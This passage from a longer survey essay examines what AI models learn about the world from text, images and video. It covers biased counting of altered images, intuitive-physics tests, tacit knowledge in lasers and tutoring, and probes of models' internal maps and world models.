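A model may ignore what a picture shows if it already knows what such pictures usually show. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, made no mistakes on the original images. They were right only 17% of the time on the altered ones, and 2% of the time on animals' legs. About three quarters of all their answers were the familiar ones, such as four legs for the puma.

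People also found some of the altered images hard, scoring from about 45% to 96% under time pressure. But poor vision alone does not explain why the models miscounted legs. Vo and colleagues trained a simple program to read the number of legs from the output of the models' image-processing parts, and it was right 95% of the time, so the correct information was available but the rest of the model did not use it.

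A cleaner test with newer models gave a similar result. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images, such as an ordinary rabbit and one with four ears, and kept most of the numbers small. People counted correctly in 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. In over three quarters of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number for that animal or object.

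Models gave the usual number of parts for about 65% of the images with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. A model checking a photograph of a newly assembled chair may therefore be more likely to overlook a missing bolt than an extra one.

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture rather than the word prompted the models to give the usual number. Warning the models that some images had been altered raised their accuracy on those images by only about four percentage points. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the main test. Turning it on for four models that anyone can download also added about four points, but they did not try it with the two commercial models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The low scores therefore measure answers given without step-by-step reasoning, and the best models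 may do considerably better when they reason or use tools to zoom in.

These errors are the reverse of the ones Shwartz and Choi found in early text models, which overestimated how often rare events happen. Here, pictures have corrected the models' estimates of what is typical, but the models still don't examine the individual case closely enough to notice an exception.

### Learning physics from video

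Video shows things that captions rarely mention, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side. Yann LeCun has long argued that machines should learn this kind of thing by watching, and he helped test the idea in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. Most video models predict the missing pixels, but V-JEPA predicts an internal summary of the missing part, which can leave out details like the exact movement of leaves.

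The researchers showed V-JEPA pairs of videos in which one contained something impossible, such as a ball that vanished behind a screen. They counted a pair as correct if the model's predictions were further off for the impossible video, so guessing would get 50% right. V-JEPA got 98% right on a simple test called IntPhys, but only 66% and 62% on two others. Even a version trained on about a week of video beat chance on IntPhys. One version did no better than untrained networks on some kinds of event, including collisions.

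The 98% depended on the simplicity of the scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic videos, many with a moving camera, to test understanding that objects persist, keep their shape, move continuously and block one another. The best model, V-JEPA 2, got 57.5% right, although it had scored 87% on the older test. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 55.6% and people got 96.4%. The models' figures are their best results from several runs, so they are, if anything, too high.

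Newer video models may contain somewhat more knowledge than their output shows. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained classifiers to judge the same videos from the models' internal activity, and the classifiers were right about 55% to 68% of the time. Even scores above chance need careful interpretation. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) warns that models can partly solve many video tests from surface appearance or general patterns of movement.

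Luo and colleagues designed their pairs to rule out that kind of success. They gave 11 video-generating models the first frame of a scene and used two other models to judge what happened in the resulting videos. A model had to show the correct outcome for both pictures in a pair, such as a box falling in one and staying put in the other. The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, did this for 31.3% of the realistic pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. Larger models and models trained specially for physics or robotics did little or no better.

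The video models usually showed the same outcome for both pictures. A model that always does that scores zero, so scoring below the 25% expected from guessing does not mean the models had learned false physics. When the prompt gave the correct outcome, Gemini Omni Flash's score rose to 73.7%. It could usually draw a box falling or staying put, but it could not tell from the picture which to draw. Gemini 4 Argon, which answers in words, could usually tell from the same pictures. Training on video evidently does not guarantee that a model will learn what decides an outcome. However, all 11 video models generate pixels, so the result is little evidence about the alternative LeCun favours.

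The habit of giving the familiar answer also appears with video. Zhang, Cheng and Peng simulated scenes with altered physics, such as upward gravity, and asked models the same questions with and without the video. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score rose from 37% to 56% with the video, so it did use information from the video. Qwen3.8-27B also got better at identifying what had changed, but its most common answer for the altered scenes was still that the physics was normal. Some of the difference may be because Qwen, unlike Sol, had to keep its answers very short.

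Sol had more trouble with amounts. In one task, it had to decide whether a third video followed the same physics as two example videos. It did well when the answer was yes, but poorly when the third video showed the same kind of change by a different amount, such as weaker air resistance. A tendency to say yes could explain part of this, but text also gives weak clues about amounts.

### Measuring the overhang

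An agent, a model that can take actions as well as answer, can collect facts that were never in its training data. Luo and colleagues tested this with 480 simulated pictures of situations close to a tipping point, such as a box at the edge of a desk or a block on a slope. When Gemini 4 Argon answered directly, it was right 74% of the time overall but 38% of the time for the pictures nearest the tipping point. When it could write and run small programs to measure distances in each picture, it made three mistakes in all 480.

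Nobody had written down how far that particular box stuck out, so no text could have supplied the missing fact. The general rule is in physics textbooks, and the model had evidently learned it. In another version of the experiment, the agent also rebuilt each scene in a physics simulator and ran the simulation. This changed only 4 of 761 predictions, because the physics was easy once the agent had the measurement.

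This is a very limited kind of practice. The agent never touched a box, and the experiment did not train the model on what it had measured, so the model would have to start again with the next picture. Measuring a picture also can't reveal how sharply someone can jerk a table before a phone slides off, because that depends on friction, which a photograph doesn't show. A simulator doesn't help, because somebody has to enter the friction first.

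A robot could measure how hard a table must be jerked before a phone on it slides by jerking the table a little harder each time and recording when the phone moved. Videos of sliding phones would not be enough, because they seldom include a measurement of the force. The robot would also have a record of which action caused the result, whereas a model trained only on video has to infer it. Babies seem to learn partly this way. Luo and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which infants explored objects that had just done something apparently impossible.

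The robot's number would apply to one phone on one table, so it would need many more trials to learn a general rule. Its records would also have gaps, since few owners would let it test how hard it can knock a shelf of wine glasses. Real trials are slow and expensive, so developers hope that agents can rehearse inside video models instead. But a video model that shows the box staying put wherever it sits on the table cannot teach an agent when the box will fall.

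## Can a model learn from text what experts cannot put into words?

Most people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but cannot explain how they do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used this example in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) to introduce tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts another of his examples, in which a witness who cannot describe a person's features helps the police build a likeness by picking out the right nose, mouth and hairline from a set of drawings.

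Nobody could write down a method for recognising faces, but computers can now do it too, because developers trained them on photographs of known people. So a machine can sometimes learn a skill that experts can't explain, if the experts' performance leaves a good record. For a language model, this depends on how much of that performance ends up in text.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided tacit knowledge into three types according to why it goes unsaid.

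- Relational: people could put it into words but have not, perhaps because they don't realise that anyone needs it. An example is where to put the parts of an early laser.
- Somatic: people hold it in their bodies. A physicist can write out the equations for balancing a bicycle, but reading them will not keep a learner upright.
- Collective: it belongs to a community and changes with it. A cyclist in traffic has to judge when a driver is giving way, and the signs differ from one city to another.

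### A laser that worked only for some builders

The laser example comes from Collins's own research, summarised in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026). The machine was a TEA (transversely excited atmospheric-pressure) laser, which runs on high-voltage pulses. A capacitor about the size of a car battery stores the charge, and a lead connects it to the laser's top electrode. Many scientists who worked from circuit diagrams put the capacitor on the bench, which seemed natural because it was heavy, and their lasers did not work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode.

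The frame kept the lead short, and a short lead has low inductance, so it does little to oppose a sudden change in current. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are. People who had spent time with a successful group could copy the frame without knowing anything about inductance. Collins and Thorne think that whoever invented the arrangement probably had inductance in mind. If so, the inventor knew explicitly a fact that was tacit for everyone who copied the design.

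Scientists later wrote the reason down, so a model can now learn it by reading. A model trained only on earlier text might still have worked it out, because textbooks already covered the physics of inductance. But it would first have had to consider the length of the lead, and models often overlook conditions that nobody mentions.

### Why physicists ignored a paper

Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn what to take seriously much as the laser builders learned where to put the capacitor. For a 2014 study, Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors, which send light through a vacuum. A physics professor had written the paper, and one recipient called it "professionally done", but the physicists recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further.

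The physicists mentioned the paper's style, a journal and an author they did not know, a small circle of authors who cited one another, and a resemblance to attacks on relativity that physicists had long stopped discussing. Collins added that the physicists' training had already taught them what to pay attention to. According to Collins and Thorne, physicists learn such standards mostly by talking in small, closed groups. Models learn from written text, and very little has been written about new ideas. Collins and Thorne conclude that models' judgement is weakest where knowledge is newest and improves as scientists settle a question in print. When they asked a panel of chatbots whether vaccines cause autism, a question researchers settled long ago, every one correctly answered no.

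Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, so the description of how they learn deserves some trust. The conclusion about models is less certain, because written records contain some evidence of several of the physicists' reasons. A program can look up an author's earlier work and who cites whom. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might learn similar standards this way, but they object that judging by such statistics would rule out every radical idea from the start.

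The physicists' standards carry the same risk, and one of them admitted that the group might miss "an unknown Einstein". But physicists can make exceptions for people they respect, as they did when they considered Joe Weber's claim that an older type of detector was vastly more sensitive than anyone had believed. Collins and Thorne do not report giving the fringe paper to a model, so they have not shown that a model would judge it differently.

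### A goat after the apocalypse

Their evidence about models comes mainly from puzzles. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two goats. The host then opens another box, always one with a goat, and lets the contestant switch to the last box. Switching wins the car two times out of three, because the first choice is right only one time in three.

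In 2023, Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Within a year or so, ChatGPT was getting this right. Collins and Thorne presume that it had learned the answer from online discussion of Fraser's puzzle, or that its developers had corrected it by hand.

In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tried a new version, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game with a car and two goats. All 20 chatbots on their panel recommended switching. A few mentioned the apocalypse, but it did not affect their answer. Collins and Thorne also gave the new problem to a group of people, after explaining the original to them. They kept ten of the 14 replies, and all ten raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer a goat, which provides milk and meat, to a car. Survivors who want a goat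 should keep the box they chose first, which has a two-in-three chance of containing one.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well people did. Two of the four rejected replies gave no reason and two disputed the original solution, so, on this evidence, at least ten of the 14 people thought of the goat's value. Hearing the standard solution first may also have led people to suspect that the new question had a catch. Two of the ten wrongly thought the closed boxes were now equally likely to contain a goat. The chatbots' answer is correct if the contestant still wants the car, as in the usual game.

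The chatbots' answers do not show that they lacked the relevant knowledge either. If asked directly whether a goat is more useful than a car when nobody can buy petrol, they could probably have answered correctly. If so, they failed to use knowledge they had, as a model does when it recommends walking to a car wash.

Collins and Thorne describe another kind of failure, which they call overshadowing: people have written so much about a problem that the usual answer overrides the details of the question. In one example, an already dead cat is put in a box with a radioactive isotope, as in Schrödinger's thought experiment. Asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later, GPT-4o answered 50%. When asked how a farmer and one goat could cross a river in a boat that holds them both, it gave a complicated series of crossings, apparently because the standard puzzle also includes a wolf and a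 cabbage. Collins and Thorne note that overshadowing could explain the apocalypse answers as well. If so, those answers mainly reflect how familiar the puzzle is, and are weaker evidence of how models judge questions where knowledge is new.

### Improvement without new text

Collins and Thorne conclude from these puzzles that models seem to get cleverer because people keep writing down more solutions, and that the models fail again whenever someone asks a kind of question nobody has discussed. They expected chatbots to handle the apocalypse puzzle differently within a year or two of its publication. But elsewhere in the paper they allow that better designs, larger models and better training can also improve performance.

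The cautious version is reasonable, and it is a good reason not to read much into a model's success on a famous puzzle. The broad version conflicts with one of Collins and Thorne's own observations. Collins gave ChatGPT a variant with solid doors in which the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes, and it answered perfectly. Collins and Thorne say it is still unclear how it did so. ChatGPT may have generalised from discussions of glass doors, but that would still mean applying an old solution to a new question.

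Comparing models of different sizes provides another check, because developers usually train the small and large versions of a model on the same text. The largest version of PaLM named the typical colours of far more objects than the smallest did, and differences in the training text cannot explain that gap.

Mathematics provides a harder test. Chuma and colleagues report that in July 2026, work with the AI model Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is roughly that if a set of polynomial formulas scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then another set of polynomial formulas can reverse it. The counterexample uses three variables, and a brief calculation can confirm it. No earlier text can have contained it, because publishing it would have settled the conjecture. Chuma and colleagues add that systems combining a trained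 model with an exact checker now prove open conjectures. These results refute the claim that models fail whenever the answer has not already been discussed in writing.

Collins and Thorne have a possible reply, because they allow that computers could contribute to "hypernormal" science, where researchers agree so completely on assumptions and methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics is closer to this than gravitational-wave physics is, since a calculation can show that an answer is right without anyone judging the author's reputation. But mathematicians did not regard the Jacobian conjecture as routine while it was open. If a field counts as hypernormal whenever a machine makes a discovery in it, no machine discovery could count against the theory.

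Systems with a checker learn from their own attempts as well as from human writing. The model proposes steps, the checker accepts or rejects the result, and further training makes successful choices more likely. Chuma and colleagues point out that nobody can state what guides the model towards promising steps, because it is spread across the numbers that training has adjusted. In that respect, the model has gained tacit knowledge through practice.

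The proofs are much weaker evidence about the judgement Collins studied, which is knowing what deserves attention before anyone can check it. The mathematician Terence Tao has observed that AI solutions often lead to fewer seminars, workshops and collaborations than mathematicians would expect. Tao says this is partly because the people who prompted the model cannot answer questions about the result.

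### Rules that a model follows without stating them

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies was interested in rules that shape a system's behaviour without being stored as explicit statements. A system could give the answers that a rule predicts by memorising every case separately, so giving those answers is not enough for tacit knowledge of the rule. Davies set three conditions, which Budding illustrates with a network that names the city where a landmark stands.

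- The inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- One internal mechanism must handle all the inputs that share a meaning, such as every way of asking where the Eiffel Tower is.
- Those inputs must have some internal feature in common that leads the network to process them in the same way.

Davies thought neural networks fail the third condition, because they represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the representations need only be similar, since similar inputs can still trigger the same mechanism.

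Researchers found evidence for a shared mechanism by altering a single association inside an early model, GPT-J. After they changed the location of a landmark such as the Eiffel Tower, the model usually gave the new location however they worded the question, and its answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. A model that had memorised each sentence separately would have changed its answer to only one wording. However, the alterations sometimes changed unrelated answers or failed to change related ones. A later study found that altering other parts of the network worked about as well, so the researchers may not have found where the model stores the fact.

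Budding's argument answers the objection that a system trained on sentences can only store sentences. It does not show that models can learn what experts leave unsaid. The location of the Eiffel Tower may be tacit inside the network, but people have written it down many times.

Grammar is a better example, because it is tacit for people as well. Most native speakers follow rules of word order they cannot state, and Budding cites fairly robust evidence that language models represent grammatical rules. Speakers did not have to explain the rules for models to learn them, because nearly every sentence people write follows them.

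### Rules inferred from tutors' decisions

A model might learn a professional skill in the same way. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using online maths tutoring for children in the first to fifth grades. Each conversation ended with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. In earlier research, interviews with four expert tutors had produced a three-step account of how they choose a reply.

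Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to write out the steps in the experts' thinking. In one version it had to use exactly three steps, like the experts' account, and in another it could use any number. In a third version it saw no conversations. They then had GPT-4o use each set of guidance to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. They also had 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring write replies, most of them after reading one of the sets and the rest after seeing only examples.

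GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 on several qualities. The table shows how much each set of guidance improved GPT-4o's own replies and how far the human novices' replies then fell short of the experts'.

| Guidance | Gain in GPT-4o's replies | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Experts' own account | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
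| GPT-4o's, from conversations, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

With the last set, the novices scored about as well as the experts. That set also significantly outperformed the experts' own account in both tests, by 0.25 points for GPT-4o's replies and 0.52 points for the novices'. The experts' decisions evidently contained useful information that their account did not convey.

The advantage of GPT-4o's guidance over the experts' account was mostly in manner. The novices' scores for caring were 0.82 points closer to the experts' scores with GPT-4o's guidance than with the experts' account, but usefulness did not differ significantly. GPT-4o had made acknowledging the pupil's effort a separate step, and about 60% of the replies from novices who had read that guidance opened with something like "Good try". The experts' account mentioned encouragement only as one option in a long list.

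Someone could probably have put this knowledge into words. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o general teaching tips from two university websites, its replies scored about as well overall as they did with the guidance inferred from conversations. Replies based on the tips scored particularly well on caring. Those based on the inferred guidance scored higher on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so GPT-4o had apparently also learned something specific to maths tutoring.

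The scoring is another weakness, because GPT-4o judged replies that followed its own advice. Repeating the scoring with a model from another company gave similar results, and eight experienced tutors ranked a sample of replies in much the same order. The tutors agreed with GPT-4o more on caring (a correlation of 0.79) than on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether children learned more. The title also overstates what the experiment can show, because the experiment tested one account, based on interviews with four tutors, rather than the best explanation experts could give.

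The ability to infer such rules seems to depend on the model. Two Claude models from late 2025 gave broadly similar results, but Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from early 2024, wrote guidance that was less helpful than the experts' account.

### What support agents gained

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. The company introduced an assistant that reads each chat and suggests replies. Its developers trained it on past conversations labelled by outcome and gave extra weight to those of the best agents. These agents are good at things that are hard to specify, such as judging when to ask another question and calming somebody down.

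Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that access to the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was 36% for the least skilled fifth of agents, while the most skilled fifth had no significant change in output and a small fall in quality. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The less skilled agents also began to write more like the highly skilled ones. These results would be expected if the assistant passed on habits that the best agents already had.

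Part of the gain could have other explanations. The assistant saved typing and linked to the company's technical documents, where some knowledge was already written down. The strongest evidence that agents learned something comes from periods when the assistant broke down. Agents who had usually followed its suggestions still finished chats faster than they had before the company introduced it, while agents who had often ignored its suggestions did not. These estimates are imprecise because breakdowns were rare.

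An experiment at Alibaba suggests some limits to what an assistant can pass on. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, gave randomly chosen support agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. These agents worked faster and got higher customer ratings, and the weakest agents gained the most. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

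As with the tutors, agents improved more in how they dealt with people than in how well they solved the problem. At the software company, however, customer satisfaction did not change, so this may depend on the job. At Alibaba, the best agents got lower ratings and had more repeat problems. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once.

### Which kinds of tacit knowledge leave traces

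Tutors and support agents who work by chat do their jobs in writing, so a transcript records the skill itself, whereas a surgeon's notes only describe an operation. This difference largely determines how much a model can learn from text about each of Collins's three types of tacit knowledge.

Relational knowledge that has left almost no trace in text can become easy to learn once somebody writes it down, as happened with the laser's short lead. Language models can also help collect it. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent that questions employees to document a company's data. In 864 simulations, it recovered all the information 94.9% of the time, and could do so without reaching the one specialist who had known everything at the start. But the employees were simulated by language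 models, and all their information was already in words. A real employee who has always mounted the capacitor in a frame might not think to mention it.

Models can learn a community's collective knowledge when its members often use it in writing, as they do with grammar, professional tone and the questions a good support agent asks first. Models have much less to learn from when the community responds with silence. Collins and Thorne point out that hardly anyone cites most published papers. If experts read a paper, dismissed it and explained why only in conversation, it can look the same in the written record as a sound paper that nobody noticed.

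Training models on recorded speech could fill some of this gap. Collins and Thorne expect that to become possible but consider it dangerous. Scientists control who takes part in their discussions, and a model that learned from everybody's conversations would lack that protection against bad ideas.

Somatic knowledge, such as how to balance a bicycle, appears least in text. A model can repeat the common written advice that new cyclists should look ahead and keep pedalling. But the small corrections that keep a rider upright are not written down, and riders could not list them if asked. A machine would have to learn them from recordings of movement and force, or by riding.

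## What do these errors show about a model's picture of the world?

A world model is an internal structure that represents how things are and how they change, and that supports correct predictions in new cases. People who argue about whether language models have one often treat three different claims as one.

- The model stores true statements. It may complete "Lyon is south of" with "Paris" because it has read that sentence or one like it.
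- The model holds internal structure that matches the world. If something inside it arranges French towns as a map does, it can work out which of two towns is further south even if no text compares them.
- The model uses that structure to decide. When someone asks where to stop on the drive from Paris to Marseille, it suggests Lyon and not Lille because of where they are.

Researchers can test the first claim just by asking the model questions. To test the second, they look inside the model or check whether many of its answers are consistent with each other. To test the third, they have to change something in the model or the problem and see whether the answer changes as it should. The first two claims may be true of a model that recommends walking to the car wash, even if the third is not.

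### Reading a map out of a model

The best-known early evidence for internal structure comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave the names of about 40,000 places around the world to Llama 2, a family of models from Meta that is now obsolete. For each name, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers a network calculates as it processes text. They then fitted a probe, which is a simple formula for reading a particular fact from those numbers:

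> estimated latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each a is one of the activations for a name (8,192 in the largest model), and each w is a weight. A computer finds the weights that give the best estimates for places with given latitudes, and the researchers then apply those weights to other places. If the estimates are still good, the activations must contain information related to latitude.

Gurnee and Tegmark scored the estimates with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for. A score of 1 means the estimates are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than giving the average for every place. Estimates from the largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world. Similar probes scored 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. More complicated formulas did little or no better.

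Some of this geography could have come from the probe rather than the model. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn where each country lies and put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place in the missing country, they calculated the percentage of other places that the probe put closer to the true spot than the place itself. The average was 16%, compared with 7% when the probe had seen other places in that country and 50% for random guesses. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model had learned a layout, because it might still have sorted places into groups that cross national borders.

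A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses such information, Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron (one unit of the network) whose activity tracked release dates in the smallest Llama 2 model. They held it at different values while the model completed sentences about when a song, a film and a book were written. The predicted decade changed in all three cases, which is direct evidence that the model used the neuron, but the test covered only three sentences about dates and none about maps.

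### Places with little written about them

The largest model scored 0.86 for places in the United States but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark expected the New York score to be the lowest because most of the places on that list are fairly obscure. The list came from city records and included schools, churches and public housing, whereas the world list left out any place whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views in three years.

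R² compares a probe's errors with how spread out the places are, so the low score for New York doesn't mean that the estimates there were further out in kilometres. A probe that put every New York school in the middle of the city would still be within a few tens of kilometres. The low score shows that the activations contained little about where in the city each place is. When the researchers left out a whole borough, the estimates there were barely better than random (an error of 43%, compared with 50% for guessing). So there was some sign of a world map inside the model, but very little sign that it included detail within a city.

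The New York places are also both more obscure and closer together, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. A better test would compare two cities of similar size, one of which people write about much more. Still, increasing model size helped most with New York, which had the lowest score. The New York score rose from 0.22 in the smallest Llama 2 model to 0.36 in the largest, while the world score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Those maps could only include places that people mention or whose position other text implies.

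### Taxi routes without a street map

A model can predict well and pass a probe test without having a coherent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on driving directions for Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points. It found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, and a probe correctly identified the model's current intersection 91% of the time.

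Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the model's predictions were consistent. Two series of turns that lead to the same intersection should allow the same onward routes to a given destination, and series that lead to different intersections should allow different ones. The researchers also sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one to force a detour. A perfect map would score 100% in every column of the table.

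| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the location | Treats the same place alike | Tells different places apart | Reaches the destination with 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, allowing for traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Even the model trained on random routes had an incoherent map. When Vafa and colleagues drew the streets its directions implied, some ran in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. They also drew a map from correct routes after adding mistakes at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes do not explain the incoherence.

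Predicting legal moves is a weak test because many different situations allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move on more than 99% of boards, even though it has no information about the board. Predicting ordinary writing may often be a similarly weak test, since many sentences would read the same if some unmentioned fact were different.

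The effect of the training routes resembles reporting bias. Shortest routes leave out wrong turns, and the models trained on them could not recover from one. The random routes included wrong turns, and the model trained on them coped better with detours. There were also far more random routes (91 million, compared with 2.9 million shortest ones), but quantity is probably not the main reason for the difference. The model trained on 31 million routes that allowed for traffic coped with detours no better than the one trained on the 2.9 million shortest routes.

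Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves, while one trained on artificially generated games kept playing almost perfectly. Experts avoid bad moves, so their games show little about what follows them.

These models were trained only on directions or game moves, whereas a language model also learns from descriptions of streets and rules. The results therefore show that a model can predict well without a coherent world model, but not that today's large models lack one. Vafa and colleagues also tested some language models of the time on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed everyone's seat. But when two incomplete sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often treated a further clue as allowed under one set but not the other.

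### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried a similar test with physics. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions of where planets would go next had an R² above 0.9999. Then they trained it a little further to predict the force between each planet and its sun. Newton's law makes this force proportional to:

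> m₁m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers searched for the formula that best described the model's answers in each of five groups of solar systems. They found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law when they applied it to a program that learned from the true masses, positions and velocities.

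Researchers use a standard probe to test whether they can find some information in a model. Vafa and colleagues tested what a model relies on when it learns a new task from limited data, which is closer to the third claim. They also trained Othello models to reconstruct the board. Even when a model put pieces in the wrong places, its board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The models had apparently kept as much of the board as they needed to predict moves.

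*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure on planets to the model's design. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no information about which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. Even after the model was trained, a probe could recover positions from the symbols only roughly (an R² of 0.86), and a model cannot calculate gravity without accurate distances.

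Liu and colleagues trained new models on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors so that the models would learn to correct their own mistakes. What the models learned depended on how many past positions they were given. When they were given the last 100, a probe could read the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit from them almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When they were given only the last two, a probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

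The models that saw more positions made better predictions, but they had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. The models that predicted less well had learned something like Newton's forces, which is the deeper description, though both are true. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would do better in situations unlike its training data. But they used probes to find the forces, so they have not shown that either kind of model would use what it had learned for a new task.

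### What a flower smells like

Researchers can check a model's answers about maps and orbits against measurements, but for the meanings of words they have to compare models with people. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used existing human ratings of about 4,400 words. Some ratings were of qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, and others were of how strongly people experience a thing through each sense or through actions of each part of the body. They gave the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini.

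They then tested whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. They found no clear shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on general qualities, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six of those on the senses and movement involved GPT-4. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports that GPT-4's typical correlation with people's average ratings was 0.77 on general qualities and 0.57 on the senses and movement. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.64 and 0.35.

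GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, which may explain part of its lead over GPT-3.5. When the models rated how strongly people experience things by sight, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's own, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 generally improved most on the qualities most closely related to sight. Gemini, which also learned from images, showed a weaker version of the same pattern compared with PaLM. These models differ in other ways too, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of images.

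Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may have been hardest because writers seldom describe how the body moves, or because learning about movement requires a body. If the first explanation is right, more descriptions should help. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work by Wu, Conde, Reviriego and Brysbaert suggesting that models improve substantially after further training on some of the human ratings. This partly supports the first explanation, but a model can learn how people rate the smell of a flower without learning more about flowers.

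More recent models have a related problem even with abstract words. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated how strongly words relate to things like emotion, colour and social life, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, close to the estimated 0.89 between two groups of people. Larger models did better.

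Chlapanis and colleagues also asked the models to list what comes to mind for words like "art". People might list a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. The people in that experiment spoke German and the models answered in English, but a second experiment with different words and categories gave similar results.

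The models evidently had information that they left out of their answers unless prompted for it. The result is therefore relevant to the third claim, but it is not evidence of a mistaken picture of the world, since it isn't false to list "creativity" for "art" instead of "awe".

### A model of the world or of what people write?

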